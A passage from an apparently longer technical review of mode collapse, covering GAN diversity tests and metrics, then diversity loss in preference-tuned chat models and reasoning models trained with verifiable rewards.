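The ring is a useful test because it is easy to count the clusters a generator reaches. A common alternative is a grid of 25 clusters. Researchers usually draw 2,500 points from the generator and call a point "high quality" if it lies within three standard deviations of a cluster's centre. A cluster counts as found if it has at least one such point.

*VEEGAN* (Srivastava et al., 2017) used these tests on a GAN with a third network, the *reconstructor*, which turns images back into random numbers. The reconstructor is trained to recover the z behind each generated image and to map the real data onto the same bell-shaped distribution that z comes from. If the generator drops a mode, the reconstructor will usually fail at one of these tasks. For example, if it maps the real data correctly, the generator's images, which cover only part of the data, map back to only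 part of the range of z, and many of the original values cannot be recovered. The resulting penalty reaches the generator even where the discriminator gives no useful signal.

*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) gave the discriminator several images at once, either all real or all generated. Suppose the generator always produces A, while the data are half A and half B. Given one image at a time, the best discriminator is right 75% of the time, because half of the real images are also A. Given pairs, it is right 87.5% of the time, because only a quarter of the real pairs are two As. Packing images together makes repetition easier to detect, so the generator is penalised more for it.

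| Experiment | Method | Ring clusters (of 8) | High-quality points | Grid clusters (of 25) | High-quality points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEEGAN paper | Standard GAN | 1 | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.5% |
| VEEGAN paper | Unrolled GAN | 7.6 | 35.6% | 23.6 | 16% |
| VEEGAN paper | VEEGAN | 8 | 52.9% | 24.6 | 40% |
| PacGAN paper | Standard GAN | 6.3 | 98.2% | 17.3 | 94.8% |
| PacGAN paper | PacGAN, four at a time | 7.8 | 95.9% | 24.8 | 93.6% |

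In the first row, 99.3% of the points were good but all came from one cluster, so quality alone is a poor guide. The unrolled GAN had the opposite problem on the grid, where it reached almost every cluster by scattering points widely. The two standard GANs gave very different results, so the figures are comparable only within the same experiment.

*Stacked MNIST* is a harder test. Each image combines three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, giving 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. A separate classifier identifies the digits in 26,000 generated images. The table also gives the KL divergence between the distribution of generated combinations and a uniform distribution. The figures for the first four methods come from the VEEGAN paper; Lin and colleagues added the last two.

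| Method | Combinations found | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 99 | 3.40 |
| ALI, another GAN that maps images back to z | 16 | 5.40 |
| Unrolled GAN | 49 | 4.32 |
| VEEGAN | 150 | 2.95 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 5.49 |
| PacGAN, two at a time | 1,000 | 0.06 |

Lin and colleagues' own standard GAN found 79 combinations, so most of the improvement came from packing. The discriminator's size can't explain the improvement, because the packed version was barely larger than the ordinary one.

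*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) had earlier proposed minibatch discrimination to stop the outputs from converging on a single point. This method gives the discriminator a summary of how similar each image is to the others in its batch. Its poor result here shows that access to several images is not enough by itself. Lin and colleagues found it unstable, and it needed about eleven times as many discriminator parameters as PacGAN.

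A combination counts as found even if it appears only once. In 26,000 images, each combination should appear about 26 times, but one that the generator produces 26 times too rarely still has a 63% chance of being counted. The KL divergence would reflect this imbalance. Because of sampling noise, even a perfect generator would have a divergence of about 0.02 at this sample size, so PacGAN's 0.06 is close to the best possible result.

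The size of the networks can matter as much as the method. In experiments by Metz and colleagues, a generator trained with a discriminator a quarter of its size produced 31 of the 1,000 combinations without unrolling and 327 with ten unrolling steps. With a discriminator half the generator's size, it produced 628 and 817. Metz and colleagues also report that reasonably large networks produced all 1,000 without unrolling.

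*Wasserstein training* instead changes the objective, replacing the discriminator's probability with a score and limiting how quickly that score can change between similar images. The gap between the average scores of real and generated images estimates the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. If the data have two equally common modes 10 units apart and the generator covers only one, the distance is 5, because half the probability must move 10 units. Moving some outputs even part of the way to the missing mode reduces the distance. In a test by Lin and colleagues with smaller networks, Wasserstein training found 314 of the 1,000 combinations, and adding packing raised this to between 928 and 966.

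### The birthday-paradox test

Photographs of faces have no agreed list of modes to count. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, therefore looked for duplicates, using the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 days to choose from. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, the chance that a batch of M contains no duplicate is approximately

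exp(−M² / 2N).

If half of all batches of 400 samples contain a duplicate, the estimated number of distinct outputs is 400² / (2 ln 2), or about 115,000. Arora and Zhang use a simpler estimate, the square of the batch size, which gives 160,000.

Their test has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of images.
2. Use a computer to find the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Ask a person whether any of these pairs are duplicates.
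4. Repeat with new batches to estimate how often duplicates occur.

Exact copies are very unlikely, so the test looks for near-duplicates. If the computer misses some, the true variety is lower than the estimate.

Arora and Zhang applied this test to GANs trained on CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a standard GAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. ALI needed batches of about 1,000, which implies that it could produce roughly 720,000 distinct faces by the formula above, or a million by the simpler estimate. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training photograph, so the GANs were not just memorising the data.

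Strictly, the test depends on the collision probability, so it measures the effective number of images rather than the number of different images the generator can make. Suppose one face has a probability of 1% and a trillion others share the rest equally. A batch of 168 then has an even chance of containing a duplicate, and the effective number is only 10,000. Arora and Zhang acknowledge that one very common image can trigger the test, and argue that this would be a fault in its own right. But according to one of their theorems, duplicates also limit how many images make up nearly all of the probability, and this example contradicts that theorem.

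The test can also reveal collapse within a category. The researchers used it on a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and examined each class separately. Batches of 50 were enough to find duplicate cars and frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed batches of 500. A batch size of 50 implies about 1,800 equally likely images, fewer than the 6,000 photographs of each class in the dataset.

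The discriminator's limited size may be part of the cause. Arora and Zhang cite earlier theory showing that a generator that produces relatively few different images can come close to the best possible objective, because such a discriminator cannot detect what is missing. The number of images needed grows only a little faster than the discriminator's size. In the face experiments, estimated variety also rose roughly in line with discriminator size before levelling off. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) found that GANs like ALI can have the same weakness in theory, even though ALI did better on faces.

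### What image scores reveal about missing modes

People judging a page of generated images may not notice that some modes are missing. Metz and colleagues point out that dropping modes can even make the images look better, because the generator can concentrate on typical examples. Researchers have therefore developed several automatic scores.

The *Inception Score* uses an image classifier called Inception. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) gives the formula as

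IS = exp(E[KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y))]),

where p(y | x) is the classifier's prediction for image x and p(y) is its average prediction over all the generated images. The score is high when each prediction is confident and the predictions differ from one another. *Poolformer* (2025) shows that it ranges from 1 to the number of classes.

With ten classes, a generator that produces clear images of only five, in equal numbers, has an Inception Score of 5, so the score can reveal missing classes. But a generator that produced only one clear image of each class, equally often, would get the maximum score of 10. The CIFAR-10 GAN with duplicate cars in batches of 50 scored 8.59, well above the 7.16 of the best standard GAN that Arora and Zhang tested. The score is also calculated without comparing the generated images with real ones.

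The *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, does make this comparison. It takes features of the real and generated images from the Inception network and compares their means and their spread. Lower is better. If there were only one feature, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distance would be

(μ_real − μ_generated)² + (σ_real − σ_generated)².

A missing mode affects the FID only if it changes the mean or covariance of the features. Suppose there is a single feature, which in the real data takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/16, 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/16. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A generator that produces only −1 and 1, equally often, has the same mean and standard deviation, so its FID is zero even though three of the five modes are missing. A generator that produces only 0 has an FID of 1. In practice, severe collapse usually raises the FID,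 but so do blurry images, so a high FID could be due to either.

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed two measures. *Precision* is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and *recall* is the share of the real images' range that the generator covers. Poor images lower precision, and mode collapse lowers recall (Simon, Webster and Rabin, *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, 2019).

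A common way to calculate recall is to draw a ball around each generated image, reaching as far as one of its nearest generated neighbours. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball. This can miss a mode that the generator has made rare but not dropped. If the data are half A and half B and the generator produces 90% A and 10% B, recall can be 1 even though the two distributions overlap by only 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The 2018 proposal was for a whole curve that includes this overlap. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* that several widely used measures give only the curve's extreme values, and they developed a way to estimate the rest.

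Another measure, *coverage*, is the share of balls around real images that contain a generated image. A few isolated outputs can inflate recall because the balls around them can be very large, but they cannot inflate coverage this way. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) trained a GAN on points spread evenly around a ring. The GAN's recall was 0.95, but its coverage was only 0.37 because its outputs were concentrated on a few narrow arcs.

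Metz and colleagues tested directly for missing images. For each real image, they searched for the input z that made the generator reproduce it most closely. A large remaining error suggests that the generator cannot make anything like that image. Of four versions of a CIFAR-10 GAN, the one trained with ten unrolling steps gave the closest match for 61% of the images, and the one trained without unrolling did so for less than 1%.

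### Whether modern GANs still drop modes

Newer GANs can pass the older tests. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduces R3GAN, which rates each generated image relative to a real one. In a standard GAN, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its outputs just past a single boundary between "generated" and "real". Comparing images in pairs prevents this by creating a boundary near each real image. R3GAN also penalises the discriminator for changing its rating too sharply around either real or generated images, which keeps training stable.

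With the same penalties, a small network generated 693 of the 1,000 stacked MNIST combinations when trained with the standard objective and all 1,000 when trained with the paired one. The full R3GAN also generated all 1,000, with a KL divergence of 0.029. The paper reports 940 combinations for StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN from 2019, and 959 for a version of Wasserstein training.

On photographs, R3GAN had better recall than earlier GANs and came close to diffusion models. Its recall on small ImageNet images was 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models and 0.48 for the older BigGAN-deep. On CIFAR-10, it reached 0.57, while StyleGAN-XL reached only 0.47 despite having a slightly better FID. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator and the FID both use classifiers trained on ImageNet, which may have improved StyleGAN-XL's FID without making its images more varied.

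A GAN can find every mode and still produce little variety within each one. When Lin, Huang and Liu tested R3GAN on simple two-dimensional data, its outputs were bunched together within the modes. Their method for reducing this trains an extra network to identify which z produced each image, which is impossible if many values of z give the same image. On CIFAR-10, the method raised StyleGAN2's coverage from 0.64 to 0.73. But when StyleGAN2 was trained with *data augmentation*, which shows the discriminator altered copies of the images, its coverage was already 0.78 without the method, and adding it made almost no difference. The bunching may therefore matter less for well-trained image generators than the two-dimensional tests suggest.

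Severe mode dropping still occurs in more specialised applications. *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)* (2025) trained several GANs to imitate the electricity use of eleven household appliances and counted how many of the known usage patterns each one reproduced. The worst reproduced 3% of the patterns, and most reproduced between 12% and 26%. The paper's own method, which separates an appliance's operating states before training, reproduced only 61%. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training.

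### How this differs from collapse under a reward

Sinha and colleagues compare the collapse of reward-trained policies to that of GANs. If a developer froze a GAN's discriminator, it would become a reward model, and the generator would do best by producing only the image the discriminator rated highest. But in a GAN the discriminator keeps changing, and an image's rating falls when the generator produces it too often. In contrast, a reward of 1 for a correct answer stays at 1 however often the policy repeats that answer.

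A GAN can cycle between modes, while a reward-trained policy tends to settle on one unless its reward depends on what it has already produced, as with REINVENT's memory of molecular scaffolds.

On the ring, a standard GAN generates samples from different clusters at different points in training, so samples pooled from many checkpoints could look varied even though each checkpoint had collapsed. A test for collapse should therefore take all its samples from a single checkpoint.

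A GAN's output can also be compared with a clear standard, the dataset it is trained to match. If a tenth of the training images show people wearing glasses and none of the generated ones do, the generator has dropped a mode. A reward can score two answers equally, but it doesn't specify whether the model should produce both, or how often, so the developer has to decide.

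## Chat models tuned on human preferences

A chat model starts out as a *base model*, which learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Like a GAN, it should reproduce the range of its training data, so a prompt with many plausible continuations should lead to many different ones. Developers then train it to give answers that people like, usually in three steps:

1. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers.
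2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer.
3. In *preference optimisation*, the chat model learns to give answers that score higher. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the reward model and a KL penalty. *Direct preference optimisation* learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, but aims at the same best policy.

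The reward model usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Suppose 55% of raters prefer one joke to another. This split corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the reference model finds both jokes equally likely and β is 0.05, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective produces the preferred joke e^(0.20/0.05), or about 55, times as often as the other. The policy would match the raters' 55-to-45 split only at β = 1, a far stronger penalty than those in earlier sections.

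### The 2022 post and its correction

Conjecture's post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a survey of 105 language models, credits the post's author, who writes as Janus, with first describing mode collapse in models tuned by RLHF.

When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, the model repeatedly answered that the question had no single answer. It gave most of the tokens in this reply a probability above 99%. The base model's replies varied widely. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97.

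Janus also edited the tuned model's reply partway through and let it continue. The new text followed from the edit for a while, then often returned to the original ending, sometimes word for word. The post calls such endings *attractors*.

Raising the temperature did not restore the lost variety. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. This can happen if, for example, the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99 and a sensible alternative 0.009, while 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally.

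| Temperature | Favourite | Sensible alternative | All nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.4 | 88% | 3.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.9 | 32% | 2.7% | 66% |

The nonsensical tokens gain far more than the alternative because there are so many of them. Changing the prompt worked better. When Janus had the tuned model imitate a Python interpreter running code to generate a random number, the model's numbers were spread more evenly than the base model's.

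The post originally blamed RLHF, but Janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Another commenter quoted OpenAI's Jan Leike as saying that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. Text-davinci-002 may therefore have learned patterns that RLHF had produced in an earlier model.

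Fine-tuning on top-rated outputs also selects answers by score. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and raters award 7 out of 7 to one of them half the time and to the other a quarter of the time. The first answer then makes up two-thirds of the selected examples. If a new model learns these proportions and raters filter its outputs in the same way, the share rises to four-fifths. Repeated filtering can therefore concentrate a model's answers without reinforcement learning.

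After the correction, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF. In some cases, the RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. But RLHF can still cause severe repetition. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes a summarising model that OpenAI had trained too hard against a reward model. Its summaries followed one template and even repeated misspellings such as "postponees".

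### Comparing the stages of training

OpenAI's models were hard to interpret because outsiders did not know exactly how the company had trained them. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models to summarise posts and follow instructions. They compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and *best-of-N sampling*, which draws several answers from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They measured diversity in wording, in meaning, and in whether the answers agreed with or contradicted one another.

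The model trained with RLHF gave much less varied answers to the same prompt than the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Its answers to different prompts were also less diverse on some measures, which suggests that it had acquired a style it used regardless of the request. However, it performed better on inputs unlike its training examples. Both models came from the same base, so this comparison is stronger evidence against RLHF than the 2022 post, but it shows only the effect of adding RLHF after supervised fine-tuning.

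*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares models' outputs with human writing that was probably in their training data. It defines *generative monoculture* as a narrower spread of some attribute, such as sentiment, in the models' output than in the source data.

One experiment compared ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books with reviews of the same books by five models. A classifier labelled each review positive (1) or negative (0). A book's average score ranged from 0 to 1 for the human reviews, but was mostly above 0.85 for Llama-2-chat's. If 85% of a book's reviews are positive, the effective number of sentiments is 1.34, compared with 2 when the reviews are evenly split. A reader who relied on the model would rarely learn that reviewers disagreed about a book.

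In the second experiment, on 100 easy programming problems, GPT-4's correct solutions to a problem drew on a narrower range of algorithms than human solutions did. This was partly an advantage, because the models' code also tended to be more efficient.

The narrowing persisted at higher temperatures, with other sampling settings, and when models were told to write as a particular person. Wu and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably how developers align models with human preferences. But comparing source data with finished output cannot show that preference tuning caused the whole gap, because pretraining and other steps in between could also have contributed.

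### Do raters prefer familiar answers?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that part of the problem comes from the raters. People tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even when a less typical answer is just as good, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. A reward model that predicts the raters' choices perfectly will also learn this bias.

The paper uses a base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is. If R_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias, the learned reward is

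R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

plus a constant for each prompt. With this reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(R_true(y)/β).

When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the bias raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose one joke is twice as likely as another, equally good joke under the reference model. Without the bias, it would stay twice as likely after tuning. With α equal to β, it becomes four times as likely, and with α ten times as large as β, it becomes 2^11, or 2,048, times as likely.

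Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

This is good evidence that typical answers receive higher ratings, but weaker evidence of a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

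The formula implies that the base model's most probable answer among equally good ones should remain the most probable after training, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. But in the 2022 observations, text-davinci-002 often gave the highest probability to 97 where its base model gave it to 42, and the post reported little correlation between the two models' rankings of numbers. This does not refute the formula, which describes KL-penalised training, because OpenAI did not use that method for text-davinci-002. It does suggest that something besides typicality bias can determine which answer becomes dominant.

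### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

The remedy, *verbalized sampling*, requires no training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this example prompt: "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user or a program then picks one joke at random, weighted by the stated probabilities. This should produce more variety because a model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, while a typical set of jokes contains several different ones.

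*Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking a model for several answers with their probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. This comparison doesn't show whether the probabilities matter or whether asking for several answers would be enough.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers. The table shows each model's coverage of the possible answers to simple questions when it could give up to 100.

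| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request in the user's message | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Same, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Plain request in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* concludes that verbalized sampling does about as well as the simpler method, or worse. The original prompt covered fewer answers than the plain request in the user's message, especially with GPT-4o. Asking for probabilities improved coverage in three of the four direct comparisons, but the request's placement, in the user's message or the system prompt, usually mattered more. These questions have lists of factual answers, so the results may not carry over to jokes or stories.

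### How often released models repeat themselves

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang and colleagues) tested 20 models released up to early 2025. It drew ten answers to each of 1,100 requests and counted the answers that were usefully different. The table shows some of the results. The *utility* score, out of 10, combines variety with quality by giving no credit for repeats and less weight to later answers.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
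|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

Under this formula, a model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would have a utility of 2.24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher.

Smaller models generally gave more varied answers than larger ones in the same family. Llama 3.2 1B gave twice as many distinct answers as Llama 3.1 405B but had a lower utility score, so many of its answers were probably poor. Gemma 2 2B scored higher than the larger Gemma model on both measures.

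Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the requests. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while five sample answers from GPT-4o all recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. One person asked repeatedly would probably give the same recommendation each time, so the comparison treats the model as a group of people rather than as one person. That standard is reasonable for a product that advises millions of users, but less so for a model meant to give consistent advice.

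The same researchers tried several ways of prompting Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro to give more varied answers. Rewording the request or telling the model to be original helped only slightly. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one raised the variety of all three models' answers to roughly the human level. The models could therefore produce these other answers, but rarely did so when each request began a new conversation.

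### Similar answers from different models

Using several models instead of one may not restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and used the embeddings to measure how similar pairs of answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

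When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, averaged 0.81. Two Qwen models once produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

The researchers also had 25 people rate each answer in a set. Reward models' scores matched the average human ratings less closely when the answers being compared were similar in quality. This could contribute to collapse even if raters had no bias towards familiar text, because under a weak KL penalty, small errors in the reward can determine which of several equally good answers the chat model learns to favour.

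Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity figures need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they will look similar even when their ideas differ.

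Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs answering the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison implied. Neither study includes human answers to the same requests, so nobody knows how much of the excess is specific to models.

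One of the criticisms suggests that the best-known example is more collapsed than first reported. Jiang and colleagues had described the models' metaphors for time as falling into two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original responses and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with a river in 90% of responses and a weaver or something similar in only 3%. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

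### Measurements from 2026

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the 2025 result, although the requests were different. Even with all 15 models pooled, 85% of the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor for time used a river, so the effective number of metaphors, as defined by the collision probability, was at most 1.38.

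Prompts that asked for unusual imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34%, among answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

A second group measured the variety of factual information. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study of 27 models and 155 topics, with 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. The answers contained about 70 million claims. GPT-5 gave the most varied information of any model, but its information was still at least 18.7% less varied than Google search results. A search draws on pages by many authors, so this is a demanding standard for a single model,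 but it is relevant to people who use a chatbot instead of a search engine.

### Base models are already narrower than their data

If preference tuning caused all the narrowing, base models would be as varied as their training text. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested this with OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training data. Pythia and GPT-Neo are base models with no preference tuning.

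Most openings in the data have only one continuation, so Wu and Farnia could not directly compare many human continuations of the same opening with many from the model. Instead, they collected 20,000 pairs, each with an opening of three to five tokens and a continuation of two to four. They subtracted the entropy of the openings from the entropy of the pairs to get the *conditional entropy*, the variety in the continuations that the openings do not explain.

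The table gives the exponential of this quantity, which works like an effective number of continuations. *Top-p sampling* removes the least likely tokens before choosing one, and *greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token.

| Source of continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Model, ordinary sampling | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
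| Model, top-p sampling | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Model, greedy decoding | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

With ordinary sampling, the models had 8% to 12% less variety than their training data. Top-p sampling removed another 3% to 4% of the training data's variety. With greedy decoding, the total loss was 31% to 35%. The sampling method can therefore account for more of the lost variety than the base model does.

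The result is surprising because next-token training penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to text that occurs in the data. The gap appeared in all three families, but the continuations were only a few words long. Small losses might add up over a whole story, or longer texts might show a different pattern. The experiment doesn't show how much of a chat model's repetition of plots or jokes was already in its base model.

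### What each stage of tuning contributes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked three lines of models after pretraining. Two, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages of tuning but lost diversity at different stages. The third, RL-Zero, skipped the earlier stages and was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. It kept at least 71% of the base model's diversity, with a median of 94%.

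The amount of variety lost at each training stage is therefore not fixed. Supervised fine-tuning can cause severe collapse by itself if its examples are narrow, as happened with text-davinci-002. Preference optimisation can remove much of the remaining variety, as Kirk and colleagues found. The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning does not always greatly reduce the general variety of a model's text, though a model can vary its wording and reasoning while still reaching the same solution.

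Think and Instruct lost variety mostly in meaning, not vocabulary, so the tuned models expressed the same content in different words. The loss was largest on tasks with one dominant solution method. Some of this loss may be harmless, because tuning also removes wrong and incoherent answers.

The evidence suggests that models lose a modest amount of diversity in pretraining and more in tuning. How much of the tuning loss comes from supervised fine-tuning and how much from preference optimisation depends on the data. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they do not support a single percentage for each stage.

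### Convergence during a conversation

A model's output can also become repetitive without further training. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. They ran this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The copies kept using new words, but the conversations soon stopped moving to new subjects, and separate conversations stayed fairly similar to one another.

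Thirteen kinds of intervention failed to restore coherent variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary 36-fold, but the distance its conversations moved from their starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning that rewarded diversity made separate conversations less alike, but only because each one repeated different nonsense. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably help either.

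Kong and colleagues suggest that the models increasingly copy patterns from earlier in the conversation. They found that parts of Llama 3 8B that retrieve and repeat earlier sequences became more active as the rounds went on. A single model given its own previous output showed a similar slowing, so the effect does not require several models.

The effect persisted in two "uncensored" models, so the researchers doubted that safety training was the main cause. But those models had been altered to refuse fewer requests, which does not undo the rest of their tuning. The five models in the main experiment were also tuned, so a fair test of preference tuning would need a matching base model.

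Much of the narrowness may also have been present before the conversations began to converge. On a scale where higher values mean more varied content, the models' score fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds. This is far less than the 0.31 gap between the models and human Reddit discussions matched for topic and length, which scored higher. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the comparisons divided the text differently.

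## Reasoning models that repeat one correct solution

Developers also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, programming and puzzles. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model usually writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and the checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. There are no human raters whose tastes could favour one correct answer over another, but the checker does not reward variety either. A valid graph colouring gets the same reward whether the model has produced it a thousand times or never before.

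RLVR is therefore a larger version of the 1-or-2 task, and one solution's early lead tends to grow in the same way. Two influential studies from 2025 looked for the resulting loss of variety indirectly. One measured how predictable the model's next token becomes, and the other how many problems the model can solve given many attempts.

### Falling token entropy

*Token entropy* is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in its answers. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that token entropy drops sharply early in training unless the developer intervenes. They trained eleven models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% while the models achieved 76% of their eventual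 performance gain.

They fitted this relation between token entropy H and performance R:

R = −a e^H + b,

where a and b are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when H reaches zero. For small H, e^H is close to 1 + H, so the curve is nearly a straight line, which would explain why the two percentages are so similar. If the relation holds, a model that has used up its entropy has no further gains to make.

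Training makes the next token more predictable when it reinforces a token that is already likely, and less predictable when it reinforces a rare one. The tokens it reinforces most are usually ones the model already favoured, so entropy keeps falling. Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that target the tokens most responsible. *Clip-Cov* limits the updates to those tokens, and *KL-Cov* applies a KL penalty to them. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method for users of the verl training library, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 45.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov, and 52.2% with KL-Cov.

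Later work found a looser connection between entropy and performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the correlation depends heavily on the task. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. A model of the same size trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on that test within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Token entropy is an imperfect measure of variety, since a model can word the same solution in many ways.

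### Whether training loses solvable problems

If each attempt at a problem is correct with probability P, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

pass@K = 1 − (1 − P)^K.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. Its average pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@64 is 99.9%. Training then produces a model that always solves the first problem and never solves the second. The trained model's average pass@K is 50% for every K, which is higher than the base model's for up to six attempts and lower for seven or more.

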